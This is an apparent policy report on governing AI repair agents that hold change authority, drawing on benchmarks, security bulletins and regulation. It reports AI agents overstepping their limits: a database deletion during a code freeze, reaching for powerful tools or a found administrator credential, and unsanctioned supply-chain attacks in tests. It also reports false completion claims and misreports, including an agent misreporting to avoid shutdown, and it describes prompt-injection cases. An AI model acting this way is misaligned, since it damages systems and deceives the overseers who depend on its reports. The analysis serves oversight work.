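*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 repair tasks built around three applications: an online shop, a business administration system and a chat service modelled on Slack. In each trial, the application runs on a fresh Kubernetes cluster with one or more faults and steady traffic. The agent has an hour, read-only access to metrics and logs, and narrow permissions to make repairs. It passes only if speed and error rates are normal for three minutes after it stops work. The repair must also survive a restart or a repeat of whatever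 triggered the fault, leave protected data intact, and change nothing outside the task's permitted list.

Agents passed somewhat more than a third of the 3,000 trials. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3%.

The agents had more difficulty completing repairs correctly than finding the fault. The median agent took its first correct step after 3.3 minutes. In 55% of trials the agent made every change in the reference solution, but 41% of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. Often the service had not recovered because the agent never cleared a backlog or duplicated records left by the fault. In nearly all the other failures, the agent broke a safety check, for example by raising a connection limit past its ceiling after setting it correctly. On tasks with several faults, agents made only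 part of the repair in 595 trials and declared the work complete in 549 of those.

An agent's report that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it has. This is mainly a problem for agents that act alone, and it is a good reason to let a separate monitor decide whether to keep a change. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest helped little, increasing the pass rate from 39.2% to 43.8% while more than doubling the average cost.

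Fu and colleagues aimed their tasks at known weaknesses of the strongest models, so these results don't mean that nearly two thirds of routine changes go wrong.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on overlapping faults, which on-call engineers usually face. It introduced about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and started the agent every two minutes with the alerts so far and its own notes. Agents earned points for grouping alerts into incidents, locating the cause, and repairing the fault while it was still active. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. A fixed runbook with no language model came second overall and had the highest repair rate.

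This test was severe. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and Tian and colleagues used two cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In gentler runs with five faults, one agent handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test. More worryingly, four agents using Kimi K2.5 increased the errors and delays that users experienced by 24% to 51%, compared with doing nothing. The runbook also increased them, by 11%.

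A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct change. Fu and colleagues cite a study, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair. *InfraBench* (2026) reports that agents in 18 configurations often restored a service but left later obligations unresolved. Both results support Microsoft's arrangement for its network, in which agents diagnose faults and playbooks make the repairs.

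Few studies test people and agents on the same work. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does so with 106 faults in live PostgreSQL databases. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators repaired 93.4% of the faults safely, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. This is strong evidence against leaving difficult database repairs to the agents tested, but weaker evidence about routine changes such as adding a server, where people and agents probably both fail less often.

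### Whether the agent resists planted instructions

The log entries that Pasquini and colleagues planted misled agents in 90% of trials, using models that are now old. A newer model may resist far more often, but its failure rate means little without the number of attempts that the attacker had. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

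| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Anyone who can load the shop's website can write to its logs as often as they like, so the last column is the relevant one for the shop. Real attempts aren't independent, because repeating a sentence that has already failed may not help, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed sooner.

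OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, does not prove that the model is reliable in other settings.

Narrow permissions don't always make up for an agent's poor resistance to planted instructions. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran six small open models on nine kinds of database holding an invented shop's records. One task was to summarise five support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction. In some trials the agent had a least-privilege role, based on the vendor's documentation, that generally let it delete rows but not whole tables.

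On four of the databases, the narrower role barely changed the loss of original rows. Between a third and a little over half of that loss came from deletions requested in the planted instruction. Kaya and colleagues made this count after seeing their main results, so it is exploratory. It still shows that "least" privilege has to mean only the permissions the task needs. Summarising notes requires no permission to delete, so a credential limited to that task would have prevented these deletions whatever the model did.

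In July 2025, an outsider got a destructive instruction into the software of Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that AWS distributes as an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. According to a security bulletin from AWS (2025), the outsider used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

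According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran when the extension started and was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line tool. Nudge Security describes the injected commands as a theoretical threat to files and cloud resources. A syntax error made the call fail, and AWS says this prevented any change to its services or to customers' systems. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

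The attacker's typing mistake protected customers, so nobody learned whether the agent would have obeyed the instruction. The case is therefore better evidence about the release process than about the agent's judgement. Removing outsiders' text from logs, as AIOpsShield does, would not have caught the instruction, because it came with the software. A narrower token or a review of each release might have stopped it.

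In October, a second bulletin, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), covered instructions planted in files. If a user had a chat open and let the agent access a malicious file, the agent could run commands such as `find` and `grep` without asking for confirmation. Invisible characters could sometimes disguise the commands. Both commands search files, but `find` can also start other programs, so a vendor that exempts apparently read-only commands from approval may give a planted instruction a way to make changes.

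### Whether the agent stays within its authority

Replit's agent builds and runs applications for the company's customers. In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that the agent had deleted his application's production database. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Kaya and colleagues recount that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible, but Replit's own rollback restored the data.

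The founder had declared the freeze, but the agent could still change the production database, so the data was safe only if the agent complied. A company can enforce a freeze by withdrawing the agent's write permission until the freeze ends. The false statement about the rollback was a separate error, and it could have done more harm than the deletion if the founder had believed it and given up on recovering the data.

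People seldom give a task limits as clear as a code freeze. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent software and relatively cheap models on 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, with approval prompts switched off. Each task had 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake could spread to shared or production systems. The correct action for each task stayed the same.

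When agents acted on a request that named its target exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. For requests that could fit several objects, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

Agents did worst on work that requires authority to make changes. They exceeded the scope of the request in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic, and in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and capacity, though the second group has at most seven tasks. For other kinds of work, the rate ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%. Ji and colleagues explain that an edit to a shared control plane affects more than the object the user named.

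An agent can also choose the right target but use more power than it needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, which the proposal for elastic least privilege cites. They gave each model six tools per task, three ordinary and three with wider powers. Any of the six could do the job, but the ordinary tools at first returned temporary errors. They counted a model as overreaching if it used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

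The overall rate of overreach with powerful tools was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On infrastructure tasks it was 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 7.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors from the ordinary tools caused much of the overreach. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 of 544 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Tools are most likely to fail during an outage, which is also when a company most wants the agent to make repairs.

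Telling a model how powerful each tool is can make it less likely to choose one with more privilege than the task needs. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a label such as "write, cost 3/10" to each tool's description, without enforcing any limits. The labels reduced overreach by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels about response times did not reduce it. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool.

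Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use least privilege. In the best case, the share of tasks that the model completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. This partly supports the assumption in elastic least privilege that models will respond when permissions count against a budget. But even in that case, nearly half the tasks were either unfinished or completed with excessive power, so the system would still need to enforce the budget.

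Kaya and colleagues tested a situation like the one at PocketOS, where the agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. They left an administrator's credential in a database table and gave the agents least-privilege roles. The agents used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6%), mostly after the database had refused a request, but in most trials they never saw it. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them (29%).

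These are small models, but stronger ones also exceed their authority. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards and published the result on 28 September 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests.

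In some runs, Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. AISI notes that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The model's task in a cyber exercise is also to break into systems, so how often it exceeded its scope there is a poor guide to how often it would do so in routine work such as resizing a server.

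OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of results could be correct, since the tests differed. If so, whether a model stays within scope depends heavily on the task, and a company can't assume that a result from someone else's test will hold on its own systems.

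OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

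Agents in a cyber test in July 2026 tried to deceive real people. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports the institute's view that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, though some agents broke rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

A repair agent that keeps trying when its first method fails is more useful in an outage, but it is also more likely to resort to an administrator's tool, as GPT-5.2 did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Developers may learn to train agents that are persistent and also stay within their limits. Until they do, a company that wants a persistent agent has a stronger reason to enforce those limits from outside the agent.

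### The case for trusting newer models

People who expect agents to need fewer controls can cite how rapidly models have improved. Fu and colleagues ran older and newer models on the same 20 repair tasks. The table shows average pass rates over all reasoning settings.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 37% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5: 36% | Claude Opus 5.5: 54% |

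Part of OpenAI's gain comes from a more expensive model. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper new model, passed only 39%. A higher price doesn't explain Anthropic's gain, because Opus 5.5 costs less than Opus 5.

Astra, the strongest model, also changed fewer settings outside the permitted list. Across all models, the agent made such a change in 448 trials, or 15%. These changes accounted for about a tenth of Astra's failures, or roughly 4% of its trials, and between a quarter and a third of Claude Opus 5's failures, or roughly 16% to 21% of its trials. Fu and colleagues hid their checks from the agents, so an agent may not always have known that a setting was off limits.

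Agents also hold back in some situations. No agent in *SRE-Marathon* attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test namespace. In the tests with vague requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a clarifying question instead of guessing in 38.3% of runs with one kind of agent software and 44.5% with another. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%.

How often an agent asks instead of guessing depends on the software that runs the model as well as on the model itself. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex software, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask. If they are right, a company could get more questions and fewer guesses by changing the software, without waiting for a better model.

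The optimists' best argument is that engineers regularly make bad changes and miss other people's, so the fair standard for an agent is an engineer's error rate rather than perfection. In 2017, long before such agents existed, an engineer at GitLab deleted the company's production database, and Ji and colleagues based some of their tasks on that incident. Tian and colleagues cite a 2022 study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of high-severity incidents. Human reviewers also approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted.

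That is the right standard, but the optimists haven't shown that agents meet it. In *DBA-Bench*, the one direct comparison above, administrators did far better than the best automated system. The gap may have narrowed since, and may be much smaller on easier work.

### Why incident counts don't give an error rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers find the number alarming. Even an accurate count would not show how reliable agents are, because it leaves out how many changes they made. The failure rate would be one in a thousand if the agents behind those cases made 188,000 changes, but one in a million if they made 188 million, and engineers might well do worse than that.

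The count also depends on what people report. A deleted production database makes the news, while a server that an agent needlessly resized may not appear in the company's own incident records. People may report agents' mistakes more often because agents are new. A growing count could mean that agents are getting worse, or only that more companies use them.

Ji and colleagues write in their abstract that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but their results show that this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, 27.0% to 46.3% crossed a boundary. Both figures are useful, but a company that wants to know how often a vague request will end badly needs the second.

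Comparing error rates per change for agents and engineers doing the same work would settle most of the disagreement. A large cloud provider could randomly assign routine change requests to an agent or an engineer, with the same permissions and checks. For each change, it would record whether someone had to reverse it, what harm it did, and whether it went beyond the request. The people assessing the harm should not know whether an agent or an engineer made the change.

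Serious errors are rare, so the trial would have to be large. If an agent makes 3,000 changes without a serious error, its true error rate is below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. At twenty changes a day, the shop would need five months to collect that many. Distinguishing a rate of one in a thousand from two in a thousand would take about 23,500 changes by the agent and as many by engineers, or more than six years at the shop's pace. The shop would have replaced the model several times by then. Only large providers, or companies that pool their records, could measure the difference before the model was replaced.

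Such a trial would not measure resistance to planted instructions, because an attacker chooses the wording and timing and can keep trying. An agent could make fewer ordinary mistakes than the shop's engineers and still open the database port to an attacker who finds wording that works. The shop would therefore still need a check outside the model on any change that grants access.

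## Governing agents as operators with change authority

A check outside the model can stop a bad change, but someone must still be accountable for the changes that go through. An agent can be treated as a tool, whose actions count as those of the engineer who runs it, or as an operator with its own identity, limits and record. The choice affects whose name appears in the log, whose permissions apply, and whether the agent can work when nobody is logged in.

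Companies already have rules for people with change authority, and most of these work for agents too. The exceptions are rules that rely on fear of punishment or on two people thinking independently.

### How companies control changes by people

ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, sorts changes into three types. A standard change is routine and low-risk, such as restarting a web server, and managers approve the whole type in advance. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change gets faster approval because waiting would do more harm, and staff complete the review afterwards.

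NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) formalises such practices. Its control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change it controls, review each proposed change for its effect on security, and keep a record of the decision. Other controls cover accounts, logs and staff. The table shows how these controls apply to an agent.

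| Practice | Control | Equivalent for an agent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of change | CM-3 | A list of changes it may make alone | It may carry out the same change differently each time |
| Separation of duties | AC-5 | Someone else approves its requests | A second agent may share its mistakes |
| Access reviews | AC-2 | Its owner checks that it still needs its permissions | The model may change between reviews |
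| Emergency accounts | AC-2(2) | Extra permissions that expire automatically | Planted text may convince it that there is an emergency |
| Logs | AU-3 | Its identity appears in each entry | The entry doesn't explain why it acted |
| Incident review | IR-4 | Engineers change its limits, tools or model | Its own explanation is weak evidence |
| Sanctions | PS-8 | None | It has nothing to lose |

Standard changes are the best fit. They are approved in advance on the assumption that staff will do the work the same way each time. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the shop should define the permitted changes by their effects. A program can enforce "resize one checkout server at a time, by one size, outside busy hours", but not "fix slow servers".

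An engineer or a separate monitoring program, not the agent, should declare the emergencies that unlock extra permissions. If the agent could declare an emergency itself, anyone able to plant a false explanation in its logs could obtain those permissions.

In an access review, the reviewer normally checks whether a person still does the job that justified the access. For an agent, the reviewer also has to check whether it is still the same agent, since a provider can switch the model without notice, as Xi found. The shop should treat a new model, tool or set of instructions as a controlled change and review the agent's permissions then.

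Control PS-8 requires a formal process for sanctioning individuals who break security rules. Suspending an agent prevents further damage, but the prospect of suspension doesn't make the agent more careful, so the company has to hold a person answerable. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that people who had little control over an automated system often take the blame for its failures. An owner who can't narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off would be in that position.

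### The agent's entry in the register

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends a trusted register of agents, with each identity bound to an authorized role. The guide also advises refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in the register, and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are actually running. The shop's entry for its repair agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
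|---|---|
| Name | checkout-repair |
| Owner and deputy | Leila, head of operations; Tom, senior engineer |
| Model and instructions | The exact version of each |
| May change alone | Restart or resize one checkout server at a time |
| May change after approval | Firewall rules for registered partners |
| May never change | Roles, logs, backups and its own permissions |
| Suspension | Leila, Tom or the engineer on call, at any hour |
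| Next review | In three months, or when the model changes |

Many companies would have trouble filling in such a register. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. Token Security commissioned the survey, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution. Refusing unregistered keys would reveal such agents quickly, but it would also stop any useful work they do.

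Suspending an agent takes more than disabling its account, because the agent may hold credentials that remain valid, have requests waiting for approval, or have started other agents to do parts of its task. The suspension procedure has to cover all of these, and the organization should rehearse it as it would rehearse restoring a backup.

### Whether a second agent can approve

Separation of duties protects against both mistakes and abuse. According to SP 800-53, it reduces the risk that a dishonest employee could act maliciously without an accomplice. Amazon's new peer review rule for production access relies on the same principle.

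Two copies of one model can have separate identities and still fail in the same way. What matters is how the approver performs on the mistakes that the requester actually makes:

bad changes that go through = requester's bad changes × share of those that the approver misses

Suppose 20 of an agent's change requests are bad. An independent approver that misses 10% of bad requests lets two through. If the approver is a copy of the requesting agent and misses 70%, because the same evidence misleads both, 14 go through. These figures are invented, but they show why a low miss rate on a general test isn't enough. The organization should test the approving agent on the requesting agent's past errors.

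Anthropic's classifier missed a larger share of the real cases in which Claude had gone too far than of the planted commands. This is only weak evidence of shared blind spots, because the two tests also differed in other ways that could explain the gap.

A copy can still be useful if, like Anthropic's classifier, it doesn't read tool output such as logs. But withholding tool output doesn't correct an error that both copies learned in training.

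Official and commercial advice gives agents a larger role as approvers. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The guide doesn't recommend running the approving agents on different models. SpruceID, an identity company, told NIST that an agent needing more permissions should ask a person or another authorized agent.

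SP 800-53 is stricter in one optional control, CM-5(4), which requires two people to authorize selected changes. The control's explanatory text describes them as qualified individuals who are accountable for the change. An agent could help either person but couldn't replace either.

An engineer can use an agent to get around a rule that requires a second person to approve each change. If she asks the agent for a change and then approves its pull request, the repository shows two names, although she both requested and approved the change. The rule should count an agent and the person who started it as one party.

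### One change from request to review

Suppose the shop's delivery partner has moved offices and needs to reach the order database from eight new IP addresses. Maya, an engineer, gives the access ticket to the repair agent.

| Step | What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent fills in a form to open the database port to the new addresses for 90 days | Maya |
| Classification | A program marks this as a normal change, because it grants access | Leila |
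| Assessment | The agent attaches a Terraform plan and the steps for reversing it | Maya |
| Approval | Tom phones the partner on the number in the shop's register, then approves that exact plan | Tom |
| Execution | The agent's request runs with a credential that expires in 15 minutes | Leila |
| Verification | A separate program checks that the partner can connect and that an unrelated address can't | Leila |
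| Review | The rule lapses after 90 days unless someone renews it | Leila |

A program classifies the change because an agent that chose the class could also choose to skip approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide likewise has the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must approve.

Now suppose the agent writes the address range as a /24 instead of a /29, so it covers 256 addresses instead of eight. Tom confirms that the partner asked for access but doesn't compare the ranges. The verification program passes the change because its test address is outside both ranges. Two weeks later, an engineer notices the error.

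The shop closes the port to the other 248 addresses and searches the logs for connections from them. In the incident review, it then looks at why each step let the error through. The form accepted any valid range, Tom's screen didn't show the number of addresses, and the program tested only a distant address. The shop can correct all three, and Leila takes firewall changes off the agent's permitted list until it does.

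Many engineering teams already review incidents by looking for causes they can remove instead of a person to punish, and this approach suits agents well. Interviews work less well. Maya can say what she was thinking, but an agent asked to explain itself would generate new text, as happened after the PocketOS deletion. The shop therefore needs to keep the agent's inputs from the incident, including the ticket, tool results and instructions, along with the model version.

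### Whose identity the agent should use

When the agent edits the firewall, it can present Maya's identity, its own, or both.

| Identity presented | Permissions that apply | What the log shows | Work at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's | Maya's | Maya | Stops when her session ends |
| The agent's | The agent's | The agent | Continues |
| Both | Only what both allow | The agent, acting for Maya | Needs a delegation made in advance |

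The case for having the agent use Maya's identity is that a person who can lose her job stays answerable for every change. The agent can never do more than she could, and it leaves no forgotten account behind when the work ends. SP 800-53's control on least privilege already covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes an agent used as a tool.

The main difficulty is that a log that names only Maya doesn't show which changes she made by hand and which the agent made, so she can plausibly deny any of them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based on public comments, warns that agents running commands under a user's account undermine non-repudiation, which is the ability to prove who performed an action. Maya and the agent also share one set of permissions, so the shop can't restrict one without restricting the other.

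Giving the agent a separate identity solves these problems but creates others. The log shows that the agent made a change, and Leila can suspend the agent immediately. But the log no longer shows who asked for the change. A junior colleague could also ask the agent to use permissions that the colleague lacks, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

Much of the industry favours giving agents separate identities. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation among the organisations that asked NIST for agent identities with their own credentials, limited authorization and very fast revocation. Okta sells identity software, so it would gain customers if every agent needed an account. The number of filings is therefore weak evidence for the proposal, though Okta's commercial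 interest doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Carrying both the user's identity and the agent's keeps most of the advantages. Microsoft's compound identity for network agents does this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), an internet standard, already provides a format for it. The standard distinguishes delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity while representing Maya, from impersonation, in which a service can't tell the two apart. A delegation token can name Maya as the subject and the agent as the actor.

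NIST also recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It adds that this will be harder for consumer services than for companies, because a website does not control a visitor's agent and may not be able to distinguish it from the visitor.

Using two identities still leaves a problem at night, when Maya is asleep. Leila could sign a delegation in advance that covers only the standard changes in the register and expires after a month. The log would then name both the agent and Leila. She would be answerable for allowing that class of change, though she wouldn't have seen the specific change. Advance delegation is acceptable for a restart but too weak for a change that grants access.

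Longer chains are harder to control. If Maya's agent passes work to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the token can list every agent involved. Under the 2020 standard, however, a service should base its decision only on the subject and the current actor; the earlier agents are listed only for information. A separate control has to ensure that each agent passes on no more authority than it received. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to reduce authority at each step.

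### The guidance from six cyber agencies

CISA (2026), the United States' civilian cyber security agency, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide, which CISA announced on 1 May, sorts the risks of agents into five categories.

| Category | An example from the guide |
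|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent and approves payments with the agent's excessive permissions |
| Design and configuration | A support agent keeps relying on permission checks made at start-up after an attacker has compromised one of its components |
| Behaviour | An agent misreports what it did to avoid being shut down |
| Structural | Several agents keep handing unclear tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources, and then accept each other's invented results |
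| Accountability | Several agents update a record together, and nobody can tell which one caused the error |

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and only the permissions its task requires. For high-impact actions, they recommend issuing credentials when needed and requiring fresh proof of identity before each privileged call. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own privileges. It should be able to delegate work without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

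The agencies advise having a person approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They want the system to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also suggest dividing work among an orchestrator, a reader and an actuator (the agent that carries out actions), each with clear limits.

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and how easy they are to undo, and keeping earlier versions of its set-up so that the company can restore one that worked. An agent that is uncertain should by default stop and ask a person. Until standards mature, the agencies would put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

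The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most of the changes discussed here, including the partner's firewall rule. But the same guide gives detailed controls for high-stakes actions, most likely because the agencies expect organisations to go beyond this advice. They also advise expanding an agent's access in stages, which again implies that some agents will move beyond low-risk work.

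The guide gives hypothetical scenarios instead of measurements, so it can't show which of its many controls matter most. Its advice to handle agents within existing security frameworks is its strongest contribution to the identity dispute. That advice supports treating agents as operators under familiar rules, although the agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always work well for agents.

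### NIST's unfinished work on agents

The questions about identity come from a February 2026 concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, published by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents inside a company. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

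Many of the questions Booth and colleagues raise also arise in this section. They ask how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, how to bind its identity to a person's for approvals, and how to trace an action back to the person who authorized it. They also ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. One of their proposed test cases is an agent in a software deployment pipeline, where agents can acquire change authority indirectly.

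The paper lists candidate standards without choosing among them. OAuth issues tokens that grant the holder specific permissions. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems, which would help a company suspend an agent everywhere at once.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a published summary of them and invites further comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) *Back to the Future* also draws on the comments. NIST criticises shared accounts, long-lived keys, broad permissions and too many approval prompts.

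*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for temporary, revocable access and a record that the agent can't alter. A broker's signed decisions could supply that record. NIST therefore supports carrying both identities. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet satisfy every principle.

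A second NIST project would specify which security controls agents need. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a complete set of controls, adapted from a standard baseline and accompanied by guidance. NIST plans five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. Digital Health Insights gives coding assistants and enterprise copilots as examples of single agents.

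As of early December 2026, NIST has not published even a draft of either agent overlay. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* offers only an annotated outline for predictive AI, dated January 2026, and the project's new name. A federal agency that lets an agent change its servers has to work out for itself how the ordinary controls apply.

### What the law already requires

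The six-agency guide, the concept paper and the ten principles are not binding, but several older rules on change control are. Those rules apply to changes to a system whether a person or a program makes them.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, through federal information security law | US federal agencies | Review, approve and record controlled changes, in all but low-impact systems |
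| DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to IT systems |
| Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, under the EU's NIS2 directive | Cloud and data-centre providers, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses | Document changes and, depending on risk, test and assess them first |
| CIP-010, a North American grid standard | Operators of grid computer systems with a medium or high impact | Authorize and document departures from the approved configuration |
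| PCI DSS, a payment card industry standard | Businesses that handle card data, by contract | Document the approval, test the change and have a way to reverse it |

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, goes furthest on separation of duties. Its detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, require the function that approves a change to be independent of the functions that request and carry it out. A bank therefore can't let one agent request, approve and carry out a change. Because the rules refer to functions rather than people, they don't clearly rule out an agent as approver. But a bank that used a second copy of the same model as approver would have to convince its supervisor that the copy was independent.

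An agent that acts alone at night is also hard to fit into DORA. The detailed rules allow emergency changes if the bank documents, reassesses and approves them afterwards. Approving a class of routine changes in advance may also satisfy the law, since this is normal practice, but the text doesn't explicitly allow it.

The grid rules were written for people and leave a gap when applied to agents. A companion standard, CIP-004, requires grid operators to check the identity and criminal history of individuals before giving them electronic access to important systems. An agent has no criminal history, and the standard doesn't require a test of the model instead, so an operator could comply fully while knowing very little about how its agent behaves.

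These rules leave responsibility with the organisation. DORA makes a financial firm's management body ultimately responsible for its IT risk, and the firm stays fully responsible when it buys in a service, which would include an agent. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result for a much simpler system in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but calling an agent an "operator" is unlikely to shift liability away from the company that runs it.

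Most infrastructure agents probably don't fall into the EU AI Act's high-risk category. That category includes AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, which covers cloud services and data centres. But the Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. The recitals give fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example, and exclude components used solely for cyber security.

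An agent that resizes servers or edits firewall rules does ordinary operational work, so it would normally fall outside this description. An agent that controlled a data centre's fire protection could fall within it. Cases in between are harder, such as an agent managing the network that a hospital's emergency systems depend on. The Act's 2024 definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers health, safety or property, and a regulator might apply it to such an agent.

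For systems that do qualify, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start of the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, a company using such an agent will have to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
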